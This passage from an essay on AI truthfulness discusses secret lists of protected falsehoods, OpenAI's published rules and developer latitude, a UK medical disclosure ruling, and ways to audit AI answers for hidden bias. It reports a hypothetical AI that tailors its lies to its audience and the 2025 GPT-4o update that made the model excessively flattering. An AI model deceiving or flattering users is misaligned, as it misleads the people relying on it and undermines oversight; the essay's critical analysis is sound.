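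The objection that no default is neutral is correct, but it applies equally to volunteering information. A company can at least choose what to volunteer based on what the user is trying to do, treat every country's heroes alike and publish the rule. Outside researchers could then check whether the system follows the rule by requesting hundreds of essays on American, French and Chinese leaders and counting how often it mentions their crimes.

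A defender of useful false beliefs might want the company to keep a secret list of falsehoods to protect, since a public list would fail the publicity test. Whoever controlled the list would have great power. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture even the bodies that judge whether AI is truthful, and use them for censorship and propaganda. They also point out that a system can adapt its lies to its audience. It could tell historians the truth and mislead only people who knew too little to notice.

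Even so, someone would probably discover the list. Suppose the system gives false answers to 50 of the 10,000 most common history questions, and researchers posing as pupils try 500 of the questions at random. They have about a 92% chance of asking at least one of the 50. People would then have reason to doubt the other 9,950 answers.

OpenAI's published rules reduce, but do not remove, the risk that its models will secretly protect useful false beliefs. The company has promised never to use system messages, its behind-the-scenes instructions to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. In 2025 it also committed to being open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, such as those made because of local laws. These promises do not bind other organisations that build on its models. An education ministry could tell a school tutor built on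 one of them to present the national past favourably. OpenAI gives these developers broad latitude over point of view, and it acknowledges that users may not know about such instructions. Its policies against deception might stop the ministry, but probably only if somebody noticed.

Some readers have also wondered whether the public rules are complete. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the public version might not include every detail but was fully consistent with how it intended its models to behave. In an online discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, one participant reported that an OpenAI researcher had said the public text was the full one. Another replied that OpenAI should then have no problem confirming this officially.

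The law limits doctors' discretion about what to tell patients more than many patients realise. This matters for AI because the discretion that doctors and teachers already use can seem like a reason to allow AI the same. Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, partly because the doctor thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. It allowed a narrow exception where the information would seriously harm the patient's health.

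The court's rule resembles the test of whether the truth would change a decision that matters. It also leaves doctors free to choose their words and timing, and an AI system should have the same freedom. A doctor has usually met the patient and can ring her the next day, while an AI system may know nothing about her except one typed question. The system therefore has good reason to ask how much she wants to know instead of deciding for her what she cannot handle. Teachers mostly use their discretion to simplify, which an AI system can do honestly by saying that it is giving the simple version.

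A further objection is that a change in one AI system's habits can affect all its users at once, whereas a tactless doctor upsets only her own patients. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. *SpecEval* (2025) gives that update as an example of the gap between developers' published rules and what their models do. OpenAI admitted in March 2026 that its models still did not fully follow its Model Spec. That month, Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well the models follow it in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), and OpenAI reported broad improvement over time.

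Shared habits could also entrench the experts' current mistakes. Evans and colleagues would therefore let a system argue for an unorthodox claim, as long as it said that official evaluators would probably judge the claim false.

Scale can also make mistakes easier to repair. OpenAI removed the flattery for everyone in a few days, while teachers repeated the cherry tree story for generations. But users could see the flattery, and they would be much less likely to notice answers that were slightly too pessimistic about new businesses. If a million people a year asked about their plans, and the answers wrongly put off 2% of them, 20,000 good businesses would never open and nobody would know which ones. A company could look for such effects by giving each update to a small random group of users first. It would have to track whether those users opened businesses or stopped taking their statins,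 because flattering answers would probably score well in a survey of how much users liked them.
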